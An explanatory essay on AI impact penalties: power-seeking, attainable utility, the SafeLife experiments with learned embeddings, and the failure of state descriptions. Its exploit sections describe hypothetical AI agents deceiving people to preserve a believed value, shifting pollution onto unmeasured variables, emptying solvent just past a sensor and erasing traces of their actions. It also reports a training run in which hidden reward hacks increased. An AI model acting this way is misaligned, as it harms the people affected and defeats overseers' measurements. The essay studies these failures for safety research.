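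Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that certain symmetries in an environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power. Roughly, if one choice leaves open copies of everything a second choice leaves open, plus more, most ways of assigning rewards favour the first choice.

Deciding what counts as "more" requires counting states, and the count depends on how the states are described. In the split-vase example, with one whole state and nine broken ones, the best state for a random reward is a broken one nine times out of ten, so smashing the vase best serves most random goals. Another of Turner's posts, *MDPs are not subjective*, responds to the objection that what looks like one state is really a million states that seem similar to us. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and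 rewards.) Turner once accepted this objection, but now argues that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics settle the question, because once engineers have built an agent with particular inputs and actions, what follows from each action is a fact about the world.

I think... that is true as far as it goes, but the engineers could have built the agent differently.

One commenter told Turner that the choice of architecture is the subjective decision, because it fixes which states and actions are possible.

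Another exchange concerned a customer-service chatbot whose state includes every message it has sent, even after the customer has closed the browser window. Under Turner's formal definition, this chatbot has the same power in every state. Turner agreed, and thought the theory should reflect that the representation of states and actions determines which rewards a designer can express. Elsewhere Turner noted that random rewards on detailed states might favour survival over death by 1,000 to 1, while rewards that depend only on being alive or dead favour neither. Measuring impact by power therefore also depends on how states are described, though this is probably a less delicate choice than which objects to protect.

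David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the usual claim as having two parts, that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and that they will therefore pursue it. The penalty relies only on the first part, since it measures what the agent could achieve with more power, not what it will do. Turner has since disowned the theorems as a guide to how trained systems behave, because real systems don't follow optimal policies and don't necessarily treat reward as their goal. That criticism matters less for a measure that calculates attainable utility explicitly, although the agent still has to estimate that utility well.

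### Wentworth's dilemma

Measures meant to protect what people can achieve face a different difficulty. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that an agent's utility function depends on variables in its world model, which need not correspond to anything real. For example, a person might believe in ghosts and care about the ghosts' happiness, $X$, with $u(X)$ representing how much the person values it. Should an AI preserve the person's ability to get a high expected value of $u(X)$, as the person sees it, or a high value of $u(X)$ itself?

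Deception counts as success if it preserves the believed value. A person who can do things that make the ghosts seem happy has a high attainable utility, even though there are no ghosts. The same problem affects real objects. A robot that breaks a vase and replaces it with a convincing copy has not changed what the owner expects to enjoy, so the penalty is zero.

If the AI preserves the real value, the copy no longer helps, because the original vase is broken whatever the owner believes. But the penalty is then undefined, because no fact about the world determines which actions would make it harder to keep non-existent ghosts happy.

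Turner accepted the dilemma and added the example of someone who is driving towards a cliff and will realise it with a little more thought. Realising this would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI that protects the estimate has a reason to distract them. Turner concluded that the formal definitions weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective.

The real value is the less troublesome side of the dilemma. Most of what people value in a house exists, so for vases and furniture a designer could use the real value and accept a few undefined cases, whereas the believed value fails even for vases. But to use the real value, someone has to work out which things in the world a person's concepts refer to, and this was one of the ontological problems that attainable utility was supposed to avoid.

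### Why events matter to people, and what to build

Turner avoids the dilemma by penalising changes in the AI's own attainable utility instead of calculating the human's. His proposal is to build an agent that measures its own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The theory behind it is that people find events impactful when those events change their ability to get what they want. The theory could be right even if the proposal fails, so it is important to separate the two, as Shah did in the discussion with Krakovna.

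Many of the strongest arguments, including the unreachable stars, support the theory, as does Turner's argument from ontological crises, in which a person's picture of the world breaks down. The commenter riceissa objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to calculate impact in this sense. Turner replied that the theory "is descriptive" and that the post hadn't yet discussed what to implement. Because directly calculating the effect on human goals looked hard, Turner suggested looking for a design that didn't require this.

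Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought that the proposal might at least tolerate errors in the auxiliary goals. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe, but slightly wrong auxiliary goals might still give a reasonable penalty. Turner's experiments offer some support for this, since agents tended to preserve their ability to pursue the correct reward even when it wasn't in the auxiliary set.

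Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why anyone should start from people's intuitions about impact instead of collecting cases of AI systems behaving badly and looking for what the cases have in common. Turner said that starting from intuitions was mostly a matter of exposition, and that the intuitions happened to lead to what a low-impact AI should do.

Getting from the theory to the proposal requires an extra assumption, stated openly in the 2018 version, that the agent's ability to achieve goals is approximately our ability to achieve goals. This is plausible for a robot that might burn down the house, since the fire would make most things harder for both the robot and its owner. It is less plausible where their needs differ. Connecting to the internet greatly increases what an AI can do, so it gets a large penalty, though the owner may not mind. Conversely, filling a room with carbon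 monoxide would kill the people in it but get only a small penalty, because a robot doesn't breathe and could pursue most of its auxiliary goals just as well.

Turner's later work makes the narrower assumption that AI systems with the wrong goals cause catastrophes mainly because they gain power. If so, penalizing the agent's own gains in power would remove its incentive to take power from people, even if it doesn't know who they are or what they want. This approach doesn't need the agent's abilities to track ours in every case, and it doesn't guarantee a good outcome in the vase or gas leak examples.

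Shah doubted that even this would leave a useful agent. A strict penalty would rule out catastrophic plans but also most interesting ones, because ambitious work usually requires resources and influence. Shah expected that relaxing the penalty enough to allow useful plans would also allow catastrophic ones.

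## Impact measured in learned representations

In the small grid worlds where researchers first tested these measures, a program can list every state and give each one its own random reward. Larger environments have too many states for this. Thirty-three squares that are each on or off have more than eight billion combinations. Relative reachability also needs a value for every pair of states, and a billion states make a billion billion pairs.

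Learning is a problem as well as memory. An agent learns how much of an auxiliary reward it can get by acting and recording what it earns. In a large enough world it almost never meets the same state twice, so if each state has an independent random reward, past rewards don't help it predict the next one.

The agent needs a description that gives similar states similar numbers, so that experience with one state carries over to others. A designer can write this description by hand if there are only a few variables. For images, designers usually train a network to produce it, and the training data and method then determine which differences between states affect the impact penalty.

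### How an autoencoder builds a description

An autoencoder has an encoder network, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original, and it requires no labeled images. Afterwards the designer can drop the decoder and use the encoder's output as the embedding.

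An embedding is too short to record everything in an image, so training tends to preserve the features that reduce the error most, usually those that change the most pixels. Suppose a camera image of a room has 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. A lamp is on half the time and switches 6,000 of the pixels between 0 and 1. A vase is intact half the time and broken the other half, which switches 50 pixels between 0 and 1. If the embedding doesn't record the lamp, the decoder's best guess for each of those 6,000 pixels is 0.5, which gives a total squared error of 6,000 × 0.25 = 1,500. Leaving out the vase adds only 50 × 0.25 = 12.5.

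An encoder that can store only one number will therefore use it to record the lamp. Any impact measure based on that number cannot distinguish the room with the broken vase from the room with the intact one. This way of choosing features is value-neutral, but it ranks them by how much of the image they fill.

### The SafeLife experiment

The main test of an impact measure in a learned embedding dates from 2020 and used networks that were tiny by current standards. It used the benchmark introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which is based on Conway's Game of Life. An agent moves around a grid, creating or removing living cells, and earns reward for building patterns in blue squares or clearing away red cells. Nearby green patterns earn it nothing, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

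Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained an agent to preserve attainable utility in this world. They proceeded in four steps:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and saved the screens.
2. An autoencoder trained on those screens and learned to compress each one to a single number.
3. That number became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to estimate the attainable utility of each action for that reward.
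4. The second network then stayed fixed while the agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the usual attainable utility penalty, with this one auxiliary reward.

The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. Nobody chose what the single number should stand for.

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty, and the comparisons below use the one with the same learning algorithm as the penalised agents. A third had the same kind of penalty as the encoder agent but no autoencoder. Its auxiliary reward was a random projection, which is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen. The fourth had a raw cell-by-cell penalty, which roughly counted the cells that differed from the start of the level. The table gives side effects as a share of the unpenalised agent's, where the paper states a figure.

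| Task | Encoder | Random projection | Cell-by-cell penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8%, with slightly more reward | Far more than the encoder | Low, but with less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75%, with similar reward | About 100%, with similar reward | Much lower than the encoder, but with less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63%, with less reward | Slightly more than the encoder | Lower than the encoder, but with even less reward |
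| Build patterns near random spawners | 39%, with 111% of the reward | 52%, with the encoder's reward | Usually no reward at all |

(Spawners are squares that keep producing new yellow cells at random. The paper also says that the projection did "extremely poorly" on this last task, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

The encoder reduced side effects on every task, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward than it did without a penalty. Turner and colleagues had expected to need several auxiliary rewards, as in the earlier grid worlds, and were surprised that one was enough. They suspected that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for most goals, so a penalty based on almost any one goal would detect the damage. Turner's reply about random goals and power relies on the same idea.

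The projection's results offer some support for the idea that the content of the goal hardly matters, since even a random sum of pixels cut side effects by 48% on the hardest-looking task. But on the task of removing red cells, the agent penalised using the projection did as much damage as the unpenalised one. If the goal's content hardly mattered, the encoder and the projection should have given similar results on every task.

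I would be careful with that inference, though, because the two agents differed in more than their descriptions.

The paper lists a penalty weight of 0.001 for the projection, while the encoder's weight rose to 0.1. The two rewards were probably also on different scales, since a sum over many pixels can be much larger than a single compressed number. A weaker effective penalty might explain part of the gap.

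The cell-by-cell penalty is an even less direct comparison because it uses the starting state as its baseline, while attainable utility compares each action with doing nothing at that step. On the three tasks without spawners, little changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells is a good substitute for counting damage. With spawners, the count rises whatever the agent does, and the agent wandered without completing its task. The baseline contributed to that failure at least as much as the state description did.

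### Larger embeddings did worse

Turner and colleagues also tested embeddings of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers on the first task. When an embedding had more than one number, the auxiliary reward was a sum of those numbers with random positive weights. They also varied the number of training levels, from 8 up to a new level for every episode.

For most numbers of levels, larger embeddings went with more side effects, even though a larger embedding can record more about the screen. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that rewards based on more dimensions were harder to learn, so the network that estimated attainable utility was probably inaccurate. A description can contain the right facts and still give a bad penalty if the agent can't work out what it could achieve in those terms.

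The pattern had exceptions. When every episode used a new level, a 16-number embedding showed signs of cutting side effects significantly without reducing reward. The one-number embedding earned less reward as the number of levels grew, perhaps because a single number can't describe so many different levels. For every number of levels, even the worst penalty setting led to fewer side effects than no penalty.

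A NeurIPS review of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) objected that the sweep can't separate the effect of a larger embedding from the effect of poor learning. That seems right. Separating them would require training the value network for each embedding until the estimates were equally accurate, then comparing the side effects.

### A score that counts only green cells

The figures in the table also depend on how the state is described. SafeLife scores an agent by comparing the green cells at the end of a level with where they would have been had the agent done nothing. The score is a Wasserstein distance, so it requires a distance between squares, and Wainwright and Eckersley chose $\tanh(n/5)$ for a move of $n$ squares. Moving a green cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares as about 0.76, and destroying it as 1. Wainwright and Eckersley call the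 measure "somewhat ad hoc".

Yellow cells don't count towards this score, so an agent could remove every spawner on the board and still get a perfect zero, provided the green cells were undisturbed. The benchmark's designers judged that changes to green cells matter more because yellow patterns grow back and green ones usually don't. When Wainwright and Eckersley measured yellow cells separately, they found that a penalty on changes from the starting state made agents less safe towards yellow cells, since the agents destroyed new ones to restore the original board.

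Turner and colleagues shrank the screens and converted them to brightness values before training the autoencoder, so the encoder could tell green from yellow only by how bright each was. The agent received the game's internal record of the cells. The experiment therefore involved three descriptions of the same board, one for acting, one for the penalty and one for the score. The result is encouraging because it shows that a penalty computed from brightness can protect green cells, but it doesn't show that the penalty would protect other things a person might care about.

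The exact percentages may also be unreliable. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and the results varied with the set of levels. In the sweep, the agent with the standard one-number encoder caused just over half of the unpenalised agent's side effects on the first task, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment. The reviewers noted that the agents' results overlapped heavily and that the paper lacked a comparison with relative reachability. One considered the work a proof of concept, though a very significant one.

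The most useful missing test of how representation affects behaviour would be to train several encoders on the same screens, changing only the random seed, and see whether the penalised agents behave alike.

### Why training doesn't settle the embedding

There are mathematical reasons to expect that they might not. Suppose the encoder's embedding is a single number, 0.8 while a green pattern is alive and 0.2 once it is gone, and the agent can destroy the pattern but can't rebuild it. A patient agent can average 0.8 per step before the pattern dies and 0.2 afterwards, so destroying it changes attainable utility by 0.6.

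If the sign is reversed, the encoder outputs −0.8 when the pattern is alive and −0.2 when it is destroyed. The distance between the two outputs is unchanged. The decoder can undo the reversal, so the rebuilt images are just as good and give no reason to prefer either sign. But the attainable utility, which is the best average the agent can reach, is now −0.2 whether or not the pattern is alive, because an agent maximising the output can always destroy the pattern later. The penalty for destroying it is therefore about zero.

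When an embedding has two or more numbers, distances can change as well. Suppose the embedding of a room is (1, 0). Breaking the vase would change it to (2, 0), a distance of 1, and moving a chair would change it to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Suppose the embeddings of all the training images form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on (0, 0).

Suppose the cloud is made up of rings, and each ring is rotated by an angle that depends on its radius, with no rotation at radius 1 and 90 degrees at radius 2. The cloud as a whole looks the same because rotating a round ring doesn't change it. A decoder that first undoes the twist also produces the same images. But the room with the broken vase is now at (0, 2), at a distance of 2.24, while the room with the moved chair is still at a distance of 1.41. This reverses the order of the two actions by distance, and changing the penalty weight can't restore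 it.

Researchers had hoped that networks trained on unlabelled images would learn "disentangled" embeddings, in which each number tracks one real factor, such as an object's position or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays the same. The original and scrambled versions then predict the same images with the same probabilities. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the result holds even with infinitely many examples.

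Even given the theorem, the design of the network and the structure of real images may lead training to favour some of these embeddings over others. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. For an impact measure, those labels would identify which features matter, but the designer hoped to get that information from the encoder.

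(The theorem needs at least two dimensions, so it doesn't apply to Turner and colleagues' one-number encoder. The change of sign does, and so does the more basic problem that one number has to leave nearly everything out.)

In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models from different random starting points and compared the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. Straight-line distances varied considerably across models. They also proved that these distances can be unique only if the decoder maps the embeddings onto a surface without curvature.

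To fix this, they measure distance along the surface of images the model can generate. The distance between two embeddings is the length of the shortest path between them, where a path's length is the total change in the decoded image along it. Under certain conditions, this distance is the same for any two models that generate the same images, even if their embeddings are arranged differently. In the experiments, it varied much less between models.

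This would undo the twist in the example of the vase and the chair by removing the arbitrariness that training adds. But the designer still has to choose how to measure the difference between two nearly identical images, and Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly affects the result. Measuring the difference in pixels would again make switching on the lamp count for far more than breaking the vase.

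### What distances mean in recent world models

No newer test of an impact penalty in a learned embedding has been found, although one may exist. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from planners that are given an image of the goal. These planners predict the embedding that each possible sequence of actions would lead to, and pick the sequence whose result is closest to the goal's embedding. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, measures closeness by the summed absolute difference between the embeddings, and a smaller model called LeWorldModel uses the squared Euclidean distance. An impact penalty could use the same distances, with the baseline in place of the goal.

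These distances work well close to the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied LeWorldModel in a simple environment where a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the embedding distance ranked positions almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Over the whole environment, the correlation was −0.17. Some places far from the goal had embeddings close to the goal's, and the planner got stuck there.

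In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found the same pattern in a separately trained copy of the model. The average embedding distance was 15.9 for positions up to 20 units apart, rose to 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 for those more than 150 units apart. Used as an impact measure, this distance would penalize an agent for a small change but add little to the penalty if the agent made that change ten times larger.

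The embedding did contain the dot's position, which Singh could recover almost perfectly with a linear formula. When Singh replaced the squared embedding distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%, with no change to the model. The learned estimate was 24% larger when the wall lay between two places, whereas the squared embedding distance was 4% smaller. You et al. got a similar improvement by measuring distance along a chain of neighbouring embeddings. Both results come mainly from toy environments, and Singh's from only one, but they suggest that a bad penalty isn't always caused by a bad embedding.

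Evidence from larger models is more mixed. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 and four other encoders on robot tasks that took 16 to 53 steps. When the planner looked five steps ahead, embedding distance reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away. But even when a perfect simulator replaced the model and the planner used the true distances between objects, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. Much of this limit therefore comes from judging progress by any distance, learned or true, since a robot often has to move away from its target first. During expert demonstrations, though, the embedding distance to the target shrank almost steadily.

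A penalty mostly has to judge small departures from a baseline. Embedding distances do best at this scale, but even there they may not reflect what matters. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, Hu (2026) tested whether irreversible steps move the embedding further than reversible ones in four simple environments, such as one where a push can either slide a cup or tip it over. Hu scored this by the chance that a randomly chosen irreversible step ranks above a randomly chosen reversible one, so guessing gets 0.5. LeWorldModel's distances scored between 0.39 and 0.59, which means the distance was about as likely to be larger for sliding the cup as for tipping it over.

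Hu's alternative is a distance with a direction:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(y_i - x_i,\ 0)$$

Only increases in the numbers count toward the distance. If the upright cup is at (2, 5) and the tipped cup is at (3, 1), the distance from upright to tipped is 1, and the distance back is 4. Hu trained the encoder so that states which often follow $x$ in the recorded data are a short distance from $x$. Since no tipped cup in the data ever stands up again, the distance back to upright becomes large. This return distance scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the same test, without any labels for irreversible events.

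This is close to a learned version of reachability, and a designer could plausibly use it as a penalty. Hu used it for planning instead, so nobody yet knows how an agent would behave when penalised by it. It would also be limited by its data, which was recorded from an agent acting at random. A change that random actions rarely reverse, such as emptying a bucket, might look as permanent as breaking a vase, even if a competent agent could easily undo it.

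### Whether separately trained models agree

The lack of uniqueness would matter less in practice if all good models ended up with much the same embedding. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming".

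Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) think the evidence supports a narrower claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they point out that common similarity measures score larger models higher even when the models have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the data and measuring how much similarity remained. They compared 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. After the correction, the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that compares only each item's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were therefore more similar to the image models in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

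You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours to the links that connect the whole set of items. They also gave each shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% disagreement earns 39% of full credit, the average score for neighbours fell to 39.2% of its original value, so the typical disagreement was roughly 10%, though only for pairs that both models counted as neighbours. When the scoring required closer agreement on distances, the tendency for more capable models to agree more also faded.

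For an impact measure, a disagreement of that size would matter only when two actions have similar penalties. Agreement about neighbours could help a measure that follows chains of neighbouring states more than one that subtracts one embedding from another, because subtraction depends on the distances themselves.

These studies compared pictures of many different things, but an impact measure has to compare the same room before and after an action. In every one of these models, a photograph of a room with a broken vase is probably one of the nearest neighbours of the same photograph with the vase intact. If so, impact measures based on these models would all give similar, very low scores for breaking the vase.

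## How an agent could exploit what its description leaves out

A penalty can't count changes to anything the state description omits, and omissions are common because designers tend to describe only what the task requires. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything that affects the time, but its designers didn't think to include the effect of sliding a box over a rug. The fastest route crosses the rug, so the robot takes it and leaves the rug dirty.

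*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), an overview by the same researchers, extends the point to impact measures. Penalties on deviation from a baseline depend heavily on a faithful state representation, and methods based on attainable utility also assume that the representation is good enough. The overview distinguishes observing a side effect from recognising it as one. A robot may have a variable for scratches on the wall but no information that people mind them. An impact measure can still penalise the scratches, because it penalises change whether or not anyone has called the change bad, but it can't penalise damage to a rug that the state representation leaves out.

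Feedback from people doesn't necessarily fix this. In the 2022 experiments, a simulated robot learned which actions caused damage, either from human feedback or by exploring. When the researchers removed the floor type from its description of the world, the robot didn't learn to avoid damage as well, because it could receive conflicting feedback about situations it recorded as identical.

Suppose a fifth of the squares are rug, and pushing the box over one of them carries a penalty of 10. A robot that doesn't record the surface learns to expect an average penalty of 2 per step, wherever it is. It therefore predicts a penalty of 20 for a direct 10-step route that crosses four rug squares, and 28 for a 14-step route around the rug. The feedback about the rug gives the robot an extra reason to cross it, even though the real penalties are 40 for the direct route and 0 for the longer one.

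Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a version of Krakovna and colleagues' deviation penalty, adapted to use what the robot had learned about side effects. The robot did poorly with this penalty no matter how much feedback it received. When given a perfect model of the side effects, it did far better, sometimes about as well as a robot that knew them all in advance, so the penalty formula was not the main problem.

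Their other solution is for a person to roll up the rug. This works even if the robot has no variable for rugs, because it relies on what the person knows. But the person has to notice the problem and be able to rearrange the room.

### Changes in what people believe

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies omissions that concern people's minds. An epistemic side effect is a change in somebody's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not explicitly call for. In one example, somebody eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while you still expect to have it after dinner. Your belief has not changed, but it is now false, so you have lost knowledge. A variable that recorded only your belief would miss this, so the description would also need to include the cake and whether your belief matches it.

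Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and then a person comes in to do a task. The robot and the person each lose one point for every action they take. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and did not see what the robot did. The table shows three ways a robot that considered only its own task made things worse for the person.

| What the robot did | What the person didn't know | Cost to the person | Cost to the robot of avoiding it |
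|---|---|---|---|
| Put the dishes away in a different cupboard | Where the dishes were | 7 | 4 |
| Knocked over a wet-floor sign | That the floor was wet | 10 | 2 |
| Left a cupboard of expired food open | That the food had expired | 8 | 1 |

In a variant of the first case, the person looked in only one cupboard and never finished the task.

Most measures of physical change would penalize these actions only slightly. A fallen sign is a minor change, and the robot could stand it up again, so relative reachability would hardly count it. The harm comes from what the person then believes about the floor.

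The researchers avoided all these losses by giving the robot an extra reward at the end of its task. The reward was proportional to how well the person could be expected to do afterward, given what the person had seen. A robot that received a similar reward but assumed the person could see everything still knocked over the sign and left the cupboard open.

This success depended on the researchers' hand-written description of the person's possible behaviour, which a designer would not usually have. The method also represents beliefs only through their effect on what the person does, so it does not penalise a false belief that does the person no harm. Penalising every change in belief directly would go too far, because if the robot does move the dishes, it is better for the person to find out.

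### Why optimisation makes omissions worse

In the examples so far, the agent causes harm because a harmful plan happens to be the quickest. An impact penalty can also steer an agent towards harm. When several plans do the task equally well, the agent picks the one with the lowest measured impact, which may be low only because the plan's effects fall on unmeasured variables.

Suppose a robot has to get rid of 10 litres of used solvent. Its description records how much solvent reaches the river but not how much reaches the soil. Each litre that reaches the river carries a penalty of 0.05.

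| Plan | Task reward | River (measured) | Soil (unmeasured) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it to a treatment plant | 1 | 1 litre | 0 | 0.95 |
| Pour it down the drain | 1 | 10 litres | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pour it on the ground | 1 | 0 | 10 litres | 1.00 |

Without the penalty, the three plans tie, and a robot choosing among them at random would release 7 litres on average. With the penalty, it always pours the solvent on the ground and releases 10 litres.

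A heavier penalty doesn't help. If pouring the solvent on the ground takes longer and earns only 0.9, the robot goes to the treatment plant when the penalty per litre is below 0.1 and pours the solvent there on the ground when it is above 0.1. A designer who raised the penalty past 0.1 to be on the safe side would increase the release from 1 litre to 10.

The result also depends on which plans the robot can think of. A robot that knows only about the drain and the treatment plant always chooses the treatment plant, so tests would show the penalty working well. The penalty stops working once the robot is capable enough to think of using the ground. Arbital argues more generally that an imperfect impact measure, to the extent that it gets in an agent's way, creates pressure to find loopholes in the definition, and that greater intelligence gives the agent more options to search. The agent doesn't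 need to want to deceive anyone, since training that simply reinforces high-scoring behaviour would favour the same plan.

However, optimisation makes an omission worse only when plans that do less of the measured harm tend to do more of the omitted one. That is the case here because the solvent has to go somewhere, so plans that keep it out of the river put more of it in the soil. If the robot is instead choosing between a sound tanker and a leaky one that drips on both the river bank and the soil, the penalty on river pollution protects the soil too. If the two kinds of pollution are unrelated across the available plans, the penalty makes no difference to the soil on average.

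### Moving effects to omitted variables or keeping them inside a cell

Adding a variable for soil fixes the solvent example, and Armstrong and Levinstein would add millions more variables. They picture the variables as the sides of a box in a high-dimensional space. The AI has to keep the world inside the box, and the designers hope the whole box is safe.

A varied list of variables is more likely to detect large effects than small ones. An AI that took over a country would probably disturb electricity use, trade, traffic and much else, so the list has a good chance of including something that changes. But ten litres of solvent in the soil would not affect the air pressure in Dhaka or the rotation of Io, so adding a million variables like these would not help protect the soil.

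Learned models may help with local effects. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect that some future models will serve many purposes and so have large vocabularies, including terms for vases and rugs even when the user's goal mentions neither. A planner could then limit how many facts it changes. In one example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model records which squares are oily, the planner can have the truck clean a few of them. But the researchers added the oil to that model by hand, and they warn that safety methods will be inadequate if learned models cover only the effects relevant to a particular goal.

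They also mention an older approach in which the planner offers several plans and the user picks one. A user who knew about the soil could reject the third plan even though the model had no variable for it. But reading the plans takes effort that people can't always spare.

Even a description that includes every relevant variable can miss changes if it records the values coarsely. If it records the water in a tank to the nearest 100 litres, an agent can usually remove some water without changing the record. When the true level is equally likely to be anywhere within its bin, an agent that knows the level can take 50 litres on average. From a thousand such tanks, it could take about 50,000 litres without changing any recorded value. Adding more tanks to the description doesn't help, because the agent can take unrecorded water from those too. Narrower bins reduce the amount it can take, but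 they also count trivial differences that the wider bins were meant to ignore. A variable for the total across all the tanks would catch this case, but only if the designer thought to include it.

### Sending effects through processes the model can't predict

Several proposals penalize only the effects that the agent can foresee, so that the chaotic consequences of moving a finger don't overwhelm the penalty. The penalty therefore misses real harm that the agent's model can't trace. If the robot pours its solvent into an ocean current that it can't model, it gets the full reward for disposal and no penalty for any harm the solvent does on a distant shore.

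An agent can exploit this deliberately only to a limited extent. To aim a storm at a city, it has to predict where the storm will go, and a measure that compares probabilities will then register the change. The worry raised on Arbital about steering the weather applies mainly to measures that compare single futures. Nearly any action rearranges the whole atmosphere, so under those measures the agent already incurs the maximum penalty and can steer the storm without adding to it. When the measure compares probabilities, the remaining danger is harm that doesn't serve the agent's goals, such as the pollution on the far shore. Problems could also arise if the agent plans with a better model than the one that computes the penalty, because it may then be able to aim for effects that the weaker model can't predict.

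Armstrong and Levinstein propose a penalty on expected information, which partly addresses this. If an AI has a low impact, learning whether anyone switched it on should tell you little that matters about the future. Their formula uses a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\ S \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, \neg X) \right|$$

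Here $S$ is a selection of the facts, and $X$ again means that the AI starts up. The formula uses the function and selection for which knowing $X$ makes the most difference.

Conditioning on the facts can reveal effects that otherwise average out. Suppose it rains on half of all days at a reservoir. Without the AI, the operators open the gate on rainy days, but with the AI, it is open on dry days instead. If nobody can forecast the weather, the chance that the gate will be open on a given day is 0.5 either way, so comparing that variable alone gives a penalty of 0. Given that it rains that day, however, the chance is 1 without the AI and 0 with it. A utility function that equals 1 when the gate is open then gives a penalty of 1.

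The reply fails if the facts are too detailed. In Christiano's model of a hurricane, anyone who knew how all the other small events had turned out would know that reversing one more event reverses the outcome. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all those events, every action gets the maximum penalty. The designer therefore has to choose facts detailed enough to expose the gate but not every sneeze, which is the coarse-graining problem again. The expectations also come from the AI's own model, so if that model has no connection between the AI and the gate, no selection of facts will reveal one.

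Someone also has to choose the utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking the AI, or another superintelligence, for a class of them that probably covers everything humans may care about, then adding more in case it has gaps. This would bring in a lot of information about human values and rely on an advanced system to supply the list honestly.

A related proposal in the same paper judges impact by how much evidence an ideal reasoner would need, perhaps fifty years later, to work out whether the AI was ever on. The reasoner receives randomly chosen pieces of evidence about the world, and the less it needs, the larger the impact. The AI only has to predict that the pollution will leave traces somewhere, not who will drink the polluted water.

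Suppose any single trace would settle the question. For an even chance of finding one, the reasoner needs about 0.007% of the evidence if the AI leaves 10,000 traces, and about 6.7% if it leaves 10. But the number of traces is a poor guide to harm. Painting a town's cars pink could easily leave more traces than poisoning one person in secret. An AI with this penalty would also have a reason to remove evidence of its actions, as long as removing it left fewer new traces than it erased.

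### Keeping the readings normal while the world changes

A variable in a description is often a reading that stands for something else. "Solvent in the river" might mean the signal from a sensor under a bridge. If the robot empties its solvent into the river just downstream of the bridge, the reading stays at zero. A statistic can also stay the same while the world changes, as in the earlier example of the AI that holds the death rate steady after curing cancer.

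An impact penalty gives an AI an incentive to keep a variable's measured value from changing. If the variable is loosely defined, this may be easier than keeping the thing it represents from changing. Armstrong and Levinstein consider loose definitions fairly safe in a penalty, which seems right for an AI without that incentive. They acknowledge a version of the problem for measures that compare only the overall shape of two probability distributions, since an AI might be able to produce a future that looks statistically normal but is tightly optimised for its goal.

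A small training run at Google is analogous, though it didn't involve an impact measure. When training put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, the share of its reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

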